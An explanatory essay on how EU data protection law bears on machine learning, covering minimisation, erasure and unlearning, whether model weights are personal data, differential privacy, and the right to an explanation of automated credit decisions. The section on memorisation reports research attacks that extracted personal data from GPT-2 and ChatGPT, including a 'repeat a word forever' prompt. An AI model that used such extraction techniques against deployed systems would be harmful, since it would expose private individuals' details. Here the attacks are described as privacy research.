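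All three methods need some data before they can determine how much is enough. Ganesh and colleagues' algorithm needs the whole table, so a controller that uses it must first collect the data it later finds unnecessary. FIDO comes closest to what the GDPR requires because it can stop further data collection.

Research since then has not settled on a standard. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed the field and found no agreed way to measure usefulness or privacy, or to weigh one against the other. In particular, they say the legal wording does not resolve the bank's problem, in which much more data brings slightly higher accuracy. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) argues that the necessary amount differs from user to user and calls the problem largely unsolved for recommender systems. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), on video systems that detect unusual events, considers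 privacy leakage alongside performance from the start, as Ganesh and colleagues had recommended.

### What a broad purpose allows

All of these definitions measure data against a purpose that the controller writes. Biega and Finck conclude that specifying a purpose is largely a matter of skilled drafting. Regulators consider "improving user experience" too vague, but a streaming company that wrote "provide personalised video recommendations" would very likely pass. Minimisation then forbids little, because a company that states an ambitious purpose can say it needs a lot of data. For example, an online shop that otherwise has no use for its customers' dates of birth could justify collecting them by declaring that it offers astrological recommendations.

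Biega and Finck reply that a company must keep to a purpose once it has written it down. A shop that collects addresses for billing cannot use them to recommend products by location. Necessity also limits what the astrological shop may collect, since it needs the day and month of birth to work out a star sign but not the year. In 2014 the Dutch data protection authority ordered Google to stop relying on "the provision of the Google service" as a purpose, and in 2020 the Spanish authority fined a bank that had processed a customer's data for sixteen years after the relationship ended. These enforcement cases concerned vague purposes and old records, not how much data a company may train on.

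The reply is weaker for general-purpose language models. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB told authorities to expect some detail about the type of model, its expected functions and what the developer already knows about its deployment. The EDPB's draft 2026 guidelines recommend that a developer that has not decided on a precise use state its objective, for example whether the objective is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use. "A commercial general-purpose model for outside customers" would seem to be enough, and almost any readable text is relevant to building such a model.

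Minimisation can still rule out details such as the name of the woman in the forum post, even if it hardly limits the amount of text. Yet a developer cannot remove every name, because a chatbot has to know who the president of France is. The developer would instead have to tell public figures from private people across billions of pages.

### Filtering the text that language models learn from

The EDPB's draft says developers should consider synthetic data and define precise collection criteria before they scrape. They should also leave out sensitive sites, as the 2024 opinion already suggested. During collection they should filter out items with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and afterwards they should anonymise or pseudonymise the rest where feasible. The EDPB says narrow criteria may be "crucial" to meeting the necessity test, and notes that developers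 cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

Some developers had described this kind of filtering before the draft appeared. Meta wrote in 2023 that it had tried to exclude sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals from Llama 2's training data. OpenAI said the same year that it had removed personal information from GPT-4's training data "where feasible". Neither company published its filter. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, gave more detail about the filtering of Dolma, its open training set. The software looks for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, masks them in documents that contain only a few, and drops documents that contain many.

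These are level 3 changes, but they are limited. A filter that searches for formats would remove the woman's email address from her post but leave her name and the mentions of her divorce and debts.

Developers also had other reasons to shrink or clean their datasets. Biega and Finck note that engineers developed techniques such as removing outliers and dropping uninformative columns to improve models or save money, and that these reduce data only as a side effect. Staab and colleagues say the same of current ways of selecting training data, such as removing duplicates and filtering for quality. They add that less data does not always mean more privacy. If a developer shrinks the dataset but trains for just as long, the model processes each remaining example more often and is more likely to memorise it. Differential privacy, by contrast, protects individuals but needs more data to reach the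 same performance.

| Practice | Reasons other than data protection law | Evidence that the law caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicate and low-quality pages | A better model for less computing | Almost none, since the practice pays for itself |
| Skipping sites that block scrapers | Copyright, because EU law lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining | Weak, although the EDPB also recommends it |
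| Masking contact details and dropping sites full of personal information | Fear of a chatbot that prints private details | Mixed, because privacy is the aim but developers rarely say which law, if any, they had in mind |
| Leaving out the posts of users who objected | Keeping users' goodwill | Strong, because Meta offered the objection form in Europe while regulators were examining its plans |

The best-documented legal effect on a training set therefore came from the right to object rather than from minimisation. To show that minimisation also had an effect, researchers would need a case where a developer left out useful text because it could not show that the personal data in it were necessary. Quality filters are not evidence of this, because they remove text that developers would want to discard anyway.

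## Erasure, and whether a trained model contains personal data

An objection is most useful before training starts. Someone who acts later can use the right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", in Article 17 of the GDPR. She can demand that a controller delete her personal data if, for example, the controller no longer needs the data, processed the data unlawfully, or relied on consent that she has since withdrawn. The controller normally has a month to respond. It may refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim or when deletion would interfere with freedom of expression.

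Article 17 does not mention models. Suppose one of the bank's 100,000 past borrowers asks for erasure and the bank has no reason to refuse. It deletes her row, but her loan helped to set the weights of the credit model it trained last year. If those weights are personal data about her, the duty to erase covers them too. Otherwise, the bank has done all that Article 17 requires, and her loan will affect the model until the bank trains a new one from the remaining records.

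A small model fairly clearly does not contain personal data. A logistic regression trained on 100,000 borrowers might have ten weights, each shaped by all of them, and nobody could work back from those ten numbers to one borrower's missed payments. A neural network with billions of weights can store far more about individuals.

### How a model can give back its training data

Memorisation means that a model stores training examples in a form that someone can recover. Language models produce text one piece at a time, giving each possible next piece a probability. Suppose the woman's forum post ends with her name, email address and phone number, 20 pieces in all. A model that was not trained on the post might at best give each correct piece a probability of 0.3, so its chance of producing the whole string is 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. A model that has memorised the string might give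 each piece a probability of 0.99, which makes the chance 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A model is therefore very unlikely to print a long string exactly by coincidence, though it could easily be right by coincidence that somebody lives in Paris.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had published. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised and compared them with the training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorised, including some that contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 a team including Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output training text. The queries cost about $200. Larger models generally memorise more, and any model is more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times in its training data.

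Models that produce numbers instead of text can also leak personal data. Veale and colleagues describe two attacks. In one, model inversion, an attacker who already knows something about a person uses the model to estimate the rest of that person's training record. Researchers used some demographic details and a model that chose doses of a blood-thinning drug to recover patients' genetic markers. Others rebuilt faces from a face recognition system well enough for skilled workers to pick the right person from a line-up 95% of the time.

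Membership inference reveals only whether someone's record was in the training set. It can work because models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. If the bank's neural network gives most reliable borrowers a 5% chance of default but gives one borrower 0.1%, an attacker may suspect that it was trained on her loan. This matters little for a bank's model, but if a clinic trained a model only on patients with dementia, membership would reveal a patient's diagnosis. In 2018, Veale and colleagues knew of no such attack outside research.

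### Whether the weights are personal data

Veale and colleagues argued that a model open to these attacks probably is personal data. They compared it to a pseudonymised dataset, which the GDPR explicitly treats as personal data even if the key is kept separately. In a model inversion attack, the model is like the dataset and the attacker's own information about people is like the key. One organisation doesn't have to hold both, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that data can be personal even if somebody else has the information needed to identify the person.

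They had reservations about the consequences of this. If each person in the training data could object to any use of the model, any one of them could block it entirely, which they thought probably disproportionate. They also found it arbitrary for people's rights to depend on a security flaw, since someone may have good reason to want to be removed from a model that leaks nothing. Removing one person's data would usually change very little of what a model has learned, so they thought erasure would be more useful if many people requested it together.

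In July 2024 the data protection authority (DPA) of Hamburg gave the opposite answer for language models, concluding in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that they store no personal data. It reasoned that software cuts text into tokens, which are usually smaller than a word, and turns each into a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". According to the DPA, the trained model has no entry for the name, only weights that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. The DPA argued that a fragment such as "ller" points to nobody.

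The authority also argues that extraction takes too much effort for the text in a model to count as personal data. Under the Court's case law, data are personal only if someone can identify the person by legal means and without disproportionate cost or labour. Extracting text from a model requires expertise, and proving that the text is genuine requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. The $200 spent on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the nine terabytes of text they used for checking. Getting past a developer's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany.

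On this view, a person can demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. A company can also keep a language model on its server without any duties under data protection law, and can use a model that another company trained unlawfully. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

The argument from fragments would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, since it consists of numbers that stand for single letters, and no letter identifies anyone. Mia Müller is identifiable because the pieces come in a certain order, and a reader learns as much from a model that reliably reproduces that order, followed by her address, as from the file. The authority is right that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set from a model, but the GDPR protects each person separately,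 so one recoverable address is enough in her case. The argument from effort is stronger, but an attacker who extracts a phone number can check it by calling, without nine terabytes of training data. The authority advises companies to install filters against extraction, although it doubts that the extracted records would be personal data.

### The EDPB's test for anonymity

The EDPB declined to give one answer for all models in Opinion 28/2024. It considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights in mathematical form, and that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. A model built to give out information about particular people, such as one fine-tuned to imitate somebody's voice, can never be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone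 is reasonably likely to use:

- the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The test applies to every person in the training data, so a model that reveals one private individual's details fails even if it reveals nothing about anyone else. Authorities should consider how much time and money an attack would take, what technology exists and who has access to the model. A model that only employees can use may therefore pass where a public one would not, because an unknown number of people can attack the public one in untested ways.

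Under the Hamburg view a developer has nothing to prove about its weights, whereas the EDPB expects it to convince the authority, with documents and tests, that its model is anonymous. Good test results are evidence only against the attacks the developer tried. If the authority cannot confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), a paper on erasure requests, takes this to mean that language models process personal data unless the developer can reliably rule out re-identification. This reading goes slightly further than the EDPB, which tells authorities to judge each case, but in practice a developer with poor evidence would end up in the same position.

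An output filter alone will rarely meet the test, because it makes leaks through queries less likely but does nothing to stop someone who has the weights from extracting the data. To address that risk, authorities should look at level 3 measures, such as choosing data and training methods that limit what a model can store about one person.

The law firm VISCHER takes a third view in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter an identifying prompt in a particular application. A translation tool and a chatbot for looking people up could use the same model, but only the chatbot's operator would have to treat the model as containing personal data.

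### What courts and regulators have added since 2025

The Court of Justice moved closer to that view in September 2025, in a case about ordinary records. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them, so the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*).

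The EDPB adopted this "relative" approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July. The final guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB told authorities to use the 2014 opinion's criteria to judge whether a model is anonymous, so the basis of that test is changing too.

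The relative approach helps a lender that buys the bank's credit model more than it helps the operator of a chatbot. The lender has only the model's weights and no loan records to match them with, so the model might be anonymous in the lender's hands even if the bank could invert it. A chatbot that has memorised the woman's forum post prints her name in plain text, so its operator can identify her without a key.

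By 2025, German regulators had not settled whether a trained model contains personal data. That summer the federal data protection authority held a *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), with Opinion 28/2024 as background.

Courts have ruled on a related question in copyright law: whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, compare two opposing judgments from November 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT's model contained song lyrics that had appeared in its answers. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the photographs it was trained on. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in such cases, and Cooper predict that American courts will take a functional approach and find a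 copy in a model only if someone can easily get the work out. Their prediction resembles the EDPB's test, which also depends on what a person could realistically extract.

The Munich judgment weakens the Hamburg argument, since lyrics are broken into tokens just as names are. The London judgment helps developers less than it appears to, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something, while the GDPR covers any information about a person, however worded. A model that outputs a paraphrase saying the woman has debts from her divorce discloses personal data without copying any sentence of her post.

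The Court of Justice may not settle the copyright question soon. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, gave his opinion in a Hungarian news publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses the trained model itself. But he advised the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled.

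### Retraining one part of a model

If a developer does have to remove someone from a model, the certain way is to delete her data and retrain the model from scratch. That may take minutes for the bank's model, but it can be very expensive for a large language model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Machine unlearning is the study of cheaper ways to remove the influence of chosen records.

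Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known exact method in 2019. The developer prepares for deletions before training:

1. The bank divides its 100,000 loans at random into 20 shards of 5,000 each and records which loan is in which shard.
2. It trains 20 separate models, one per shard.
3. For a new applicant, it asks all 20 models and averages their answers.
4. When a borrower asks for erasure, it deletes her row and retrains only the model for her shard, on the remaining 4,999 loans.

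The other 19 models were never trained on her loan, so the bank can be certain it has removed every trace of the loan after repeating only 5% of the training. The researchers saved more work by training each model on its shard in slices and storing a copy of the model after each slice. If the deleted row was in the fourth slice, training can resume from the copy made after the third.

The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A given shard has a 19/20, or 0.95, chance of being unaffected by one random deletion, and a 0.95ᵏ chance of being unaffected by k deletions. If the bank handles k requests together, it should expect to retrain a share of 1 − 0.95ᵏ of the shards.

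| Requests handled together | Share retrained, 20 shards | Share retrained, 100 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

With 20 shards, 50 requests out of 100,000 borrowers remove nearly all the benefit. More shards help, but each model learns from fewer loans. Under the error formula from the example on minimisation, 0.10 + 1/√n, a model trained on all 100,000 loans is wrong about 10.3% of applicants, one trained on 5,000 about 11.4% and one trained on 1,000 about 13.2%. Averaging the models' answers recovers some of the lost accuracy, though how much depends on the task. In the researchers' tests, the method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers and only 1.36 times faster on a harder task with a large image collection.

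Sharding works poorly for language models. Twenty small models, each trained on a twentieth of the web, are much worse than one model trained on all of it. The woman's post may also be quoted on other pages, in several shards, and the developer would have to find every copy. Veale and colleagues observed in 2018 that developers could not add unlearning methods to existing systems without rebuilding the whole process. That is still true of sharding, and *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large models.

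### Adjusting the weights instead

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its weights a little. The simplest method runs training in reverse on the text that the developer wants to remove, raising the error there, and continues ordinary training on other text so that the model keeps its abilities. The developer minimises

−error(text to forget) + λ · error(text to keep),

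where λ sets how much weight the second aim gets. This takes a tiny fraction of the original computing, but it comes with no proof that the information is gone. The model's answers are the main evidence, and a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it.

Two sets of experiments from 2024 found that this often happens. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues took models that had gone through unlearning and rounded their weights to fewer digits, which people routinely do to run a model on cheaper hardware. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After rounding to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

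Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes information from models. They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and asked about the others. If the information had been removed, retraining on some facts should not have helped the models recall unrelated ones. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

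Rounding in particular is a means "reasonably likely to be used" in the GDPR's sense, because anyone who runs a published model on a home computer may do it without meaning to recover anything. A developer that relies on approximate unlearning to satisfy the EDPB's test would at least have to repeat its own tests on rounded and retrained versions of the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB mentions unlearning only as something developers might consider when people report that a model has reproduced their data.

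### Training so that there is little to erase

Differential privacy limits what a model can store about anyone in the first place. This is useful because deleting a person's record can expose what was in it. Suppose the bank publishes the average debt of its 100,000 borrowers, €8,000, and after the woman's deletion publishes the new average for the remaining 99,999, which is €7,999.68. Anyone who has both figures can work out the totals, subtract one from the other and find that she owed about €40,000.

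The bank can prevent this by adding a small random number to each average it publishes. If it counts no debt above €100,000, one person can move the average by only about €1, so noise of a few euros hides her and barely affects the result. The general definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

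Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, including a person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that record, apart from a tiny probability δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, which is strong protection. At ε = 2 it is 7.4, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, so large that the formal guarantee means little.

Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google developed a practical way to train neural networks with differential privacy in 2016. At each training step, the program calculates how each record would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, adds noise to the sum and then updates the weights. The parameter ε limits how much any one record can affect the result. If ε is small, the finished model is nearly the same as one trained without a given person's record, so there is little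 to remove if that person requests erasure. No other method comes as close as this one to meeting what the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asks for.

Veale and colleagues pointed out that differentially private training takes a lot of computing and that small programming errors can undo the protection. The noise must also be large enough to hide the most unusual person in the data, who is often the one most in need of protection, and that much noise can make the results useless. Google's VaultGemma, published in September 2025, shows how far the technique had come. Google trained the whole billion-weight model with ε at 2, and it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers single stretches of 1,024 tokens, so it does not protect a fact about someone that appears in many places on the web.

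Federated learning trains a model without collecting the raw data in one place. A company sends its current model to many phones, and each phone trains it briefly on its owner's data and sends back only the change in the weights. The company averages the changes, updates the model and repeats the process. Because a change in weights can itself reveal what the phone's owner typed, companies often combine the method with differential privacy.

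Google does this for Gboard, its phone keyboard. In 2024 it wrote that all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction now had differential privacy guarantees, and that it would require them for every future launch. This is a level 3 change in a very widely used product. But the link to European law is weak. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google, who introduced federated learning in February 2016, presented it as an application of data minimisation, but they took that principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. Google also had a good commercial reason to avoid collecting everything that people type on their phones. The GDPR may have made the investment easier to justify, but nothing in these accounts shows that Google would have trained the keyboard differently without it.

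### Blocking the answer

Most of these methods take a lot of computation or work imperfectly, and a filter that blocks certain outputs is easier to add. Search engines set the pattern for filtering. When the Court of Justice recognised a right to be forgotten in 2014, it required Google to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name, but the web pages themselves could stay online. Veale and colleagues noted that Google apparently left the links in its trained search model and filtered them out before showing the results. The Hamburg authority's reading would extend this approach to chatbots, since it limits erasure to inputs and outputs.

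Output filters can be crude. In April 2024 noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. Filters on names also affect everyone who shares the name. Late in 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write one ordinary English name, and OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake.

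A filter may be the only quick remedy for false statements. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway because ChatGPT had falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The answer also included true details of his life. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, 2026) reports that the Irish authority is now handling the case. OpenAI had no training record of the murders to delete, so neither retraining without the man's data nor sharding would reliably have prevented the answer. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the claim, but noyb argued that the false information could still be in the model.

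Blocking is a level 2 change and leaves the weights unchanged. It works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters.

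## The right to an explanation of automated decisions

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are meant for people such as a loan applicant whom a bank's model has turned down. She wants to know why, and perhaps to have a person review her case. Deleting data or blocking a chatbot's answers would not help her. Machine learning researchers discussed these rules a great deal before 2018, because some expected them to rule out models that nobody can explain.

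### What the articles and the recital say

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated means. The 1995 directive extended it to other decisions. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

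A controller may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she gives explicit consent. When the controller relies on contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

Articles 13 to 15 require a controller to tell people that it takes automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of those decisions. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 whenever the person asks for the information.

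None of these articles contains the word "explanation", but Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

People in this debate often run together three different things that a refused applicant might get.

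| | What the bank provides | Basis in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the system | "We score applicants on income and missed payments, and refuse those below a threshold" | Articles 13 to 15 |
| Reasons for one decision | "Your income earned you six points, your missed payment cost you three, and you needed four" | Recital 71, and Article 15 as the Court of Justice now reads it |
| Human review | A loan officer looks at the application again and can reverse the refusal | Article 22 |

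A bank can provide any one of these without the others. For example, a loan officer can uphold a refusal without giving reasons, or the bank can explain a refusal in detail without anyone reconsidering it.

The right to human review covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from the national regulators, human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to overrule the model and must not routinely apply its output. Veale and colleagues argued that if a bank expects its model to judge applicants better than its staff do, an officer who regularly overrules it will be acting arbitrarily or doing harm, so the bank can hardly claim that the officer's input is meaningful. On this reading, decisions made with a model that outperforms people always count as solely automated.

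In 2018, *GDPR uncertainty could spell trouble for machine learning*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that banks did not know whether Article 22 was a ban or a right that customers had to invoke. If customers had to invoke it, a bank could automate every refusal and provide a loan officer only to the few who asked. Banks also did not know how much human checking would be enough. One consultant doubted that having staff check one decision in a million would be enough, but expected that the courts would have to decide. He suggested adding a human step to the process, which is a level 2 change and leaves the model as it is.

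### The dispute over whether the right exists

In the 2016 workshop paper that made the "right to explanation" famous, the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Their argument had three premises: Articles 13 to 15 require meaningful information about a decision's logic; people can explain an algorithm only if they can put the trained model into words and understand it; and the most powerful methods, such as neural networks, produce models that nobody can understand in that way. If all three are true, the law puts pressure on developers at level 4. Goodman and Flaxman welcomed this as a challenge for computer scientists.

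Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, disputed the premise about Articles 13 to 15, arguing that these articles require only an account of the system, not reasons for a particular decision. A bank, for example, must give the information in Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so that information cannot include reasons for its decision. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future. Regulators' guidance partly supported them. According to Veale and colleagues, it did not require controllers to tailor the notices under Articles 13 and 14 to the person's situation.

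Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the same words can require more at a later stage, because an applicant can use Article 15 after she has been refused, when there is a decision to explain. They also argued that information is "meaningful" only if it is meaningful to her and helps her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They doubted that explaining the system differs from explaining one decision, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input is a rule, and anyone who knows the rule and her own data can work out why she got her result.

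This last point holds for a rule with two inputs, but the complete rule for a neural network with hundreds of inputs is a list of weights from which the applicant would learn nothing. The difference between the two kinds of information therefore matters most for the complicated models that started the debate. Wachter and colleagues' timing argument is convincing for Articles 13 and 14 but weak for Article 15, which does not limit when a person may ask.

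The other legal argument concerned Recital 71. Wachter and colleagues had good historical evidence that the right to an explanation was not meant to be binding. The European Parliament's 2014 draft put the right in the article itself, but the final text moved it to the recital, which suggests that lawmakers chose not to make it binding. Defenders of the right answered that Article 22 uses the words "at least" before its list of required safeguards, so a court could add to them, and that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

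In 2017, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale asked whether the right would help anyone. They thought that few people have the time or knowledge to use an explanation, just as few read privacy policies, and warned of a "transparency fallacy" in which a formal right takes the place of real protection. Explaining why a bank refused one applicant also does little to show whether it refuses too many women or too many people from one district, because the explanation does not compare applicants. They put more hope in duties on developers, such as impact assessments and data protection by design.

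### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, because of SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details and weightings secret. Germany's highest civil court had held in 2014 that SCHUFA did not have to disclose its formula. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

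That argument would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, which answered the question that had troubled the banks in 2018.

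The second ruling came on 27 February 2025 and concerned the explanation itself. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for the logic behind the check, and Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. The controller must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. A controller that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the controller's interest against the person's. Rijo writes that a controller cannot use the claim simply to refuse an answer.

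Selbst and Powles had therefore been closer to the Court's view of Article 15. The argument that the recital was not binding turned out not to matter much, because the Court found the right in the article itself. But the judgment does not support Goodman and Flaxman's premise that a company can explain only a model that people understand. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank can find that out for any model by changing the inputs and running the model again.

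### A counterfactual explanation, worked through

This is called a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, proposed it with Chris Russell in 2017 as something companies could offer anyway, without revealing the model's internal workings.

Suppose the bank scores applicants by

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments,

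and approves anyone with a score of at least 4. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, and the bank refuses her. With an income of €35,000 she would score 7 − 3 = 4. The bank can write to her: "We would have approved your application if your income had been €35,000."

It could also have written that it would have approved her if she had not missed a payment, since she would then have scored 6. A program that generates these letters needs a way to choose, and the usual one is to look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If x is the applicant's data, x′ the changed data and f the score, the program minimises

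d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ, subject to f(x′) ≥ 4,

where sᵢ is the typical spread of input i among the bank's customers. Dividing by the spread allows the program to compare euros with missed payments. If incomes typically differ by €10,000 and missed payments by one, raising her income by €5,000 is a change of 0.5 and removing the missed payment is a change of 1, so the letter mentions income. If incomes typically differ by only €4,000, the income change counts as 1.25 and the letter mentions the missed payment instead. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases.

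The choice matters to her if, for example, she paid on time and the bank recorded the payment late. After a letter about income, she would look for a better-paid job, but if the letter mentioned the missed payment, she would find the error and easily qualify once the bank corrected it. Since the Court tied the explanation to the right to contest a decision, a bank that sends only the letter about income may be explaining too little. It would be safer for the bank to list both changes and the data it used.

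Even a list of changes shows only part of the rule. The income that an applicant needs depends on her record:

| Missed payments | Income needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | €20,000 |
| 1 | €35,000 |
| 2 | €50,000 |

One missed payment counts against an applicant as much as having €15,000 less income. She might well think this unfair, but she cannot see it from a letter that gives the figure €35,000. Two refused applicants could work it out by comparing letters. If one has missed one payment and the other two, their letters give €35,000 and €50,000, and if they guess that the score is a simple sum, they have the whole rule. This is the strongest case for treating such letters as a risk to trade secrets. For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, outsiders would need far more letters.

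A counterfactual also does not guarantee approval later. If the bank raises the threshold to 5 next year, the applicant will need €40,000, so she may return with €35,000 and be refused again.

The explanation does not change the model's two weights or its threshold, and the bank could produce the same letter from a neural network, so the letter is a level 2 change.

### What regulators, courts and lenders did next

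National authorities had begun to require specific reasons rather than general accounts even before the Court of Justice ruled. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its website automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank told him only in general terms how its scoring worked. It accepted the fine and changed its processes. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for a similar failure. On 28 May 2025, three months after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an Austrian court applied it and ordered a credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks.

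In the largest case, which concerned work rather than credit, the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for fraud or poor ratings, and could remove them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The regulator objected that Uber gave no warning and that no human had reviewed the decisions first. The fine is the second largest ever under the GDPR, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), and Uber is appealing. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court had already ordered Uber to explain some of these decisions to drivers and found its human review little more than symbolic.

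As the regulators described them, all of these failures can be fixed at levels 1 and 2. Uber could keep its fraud-detection software and have employees check the results, and the Berlin bank could keep its scoring model and write better letters.

SCHUFA first responded to the ruling in its case by disputing that most of its business was affected. It said its customers had told it that the score was important but usually not the only factor in whether they signed a contract. If a lender can show this, Article 22 does not cover the score, and the score need not change. Applicants cannot easily check whether the lender's staff actually consider anything else.

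### Whether anyone chose a simpler model

The best candidate for a deeper change also comes from SCHUFA, which in 2025 presented a new score that adds up points for twelve criteria, so that consumers can check the sum themselves. This is a level 4 change because the new score is a different and simpler model. The 2023 ruling and the Dun & Bradstreet case, which was still pending for part of the time SCHUFA was developing the score, gave it a legal reason to change. But campaigners had also been attacking its secrecy for years, and in 2018 the OpenSCHUFA project asked thousands of people to donate their credit reports so that volunteers could work out the formula. SCHUFA had long said that its earlier scores came from logistic regression, so it moved from a fairly simple model to a very simple one.

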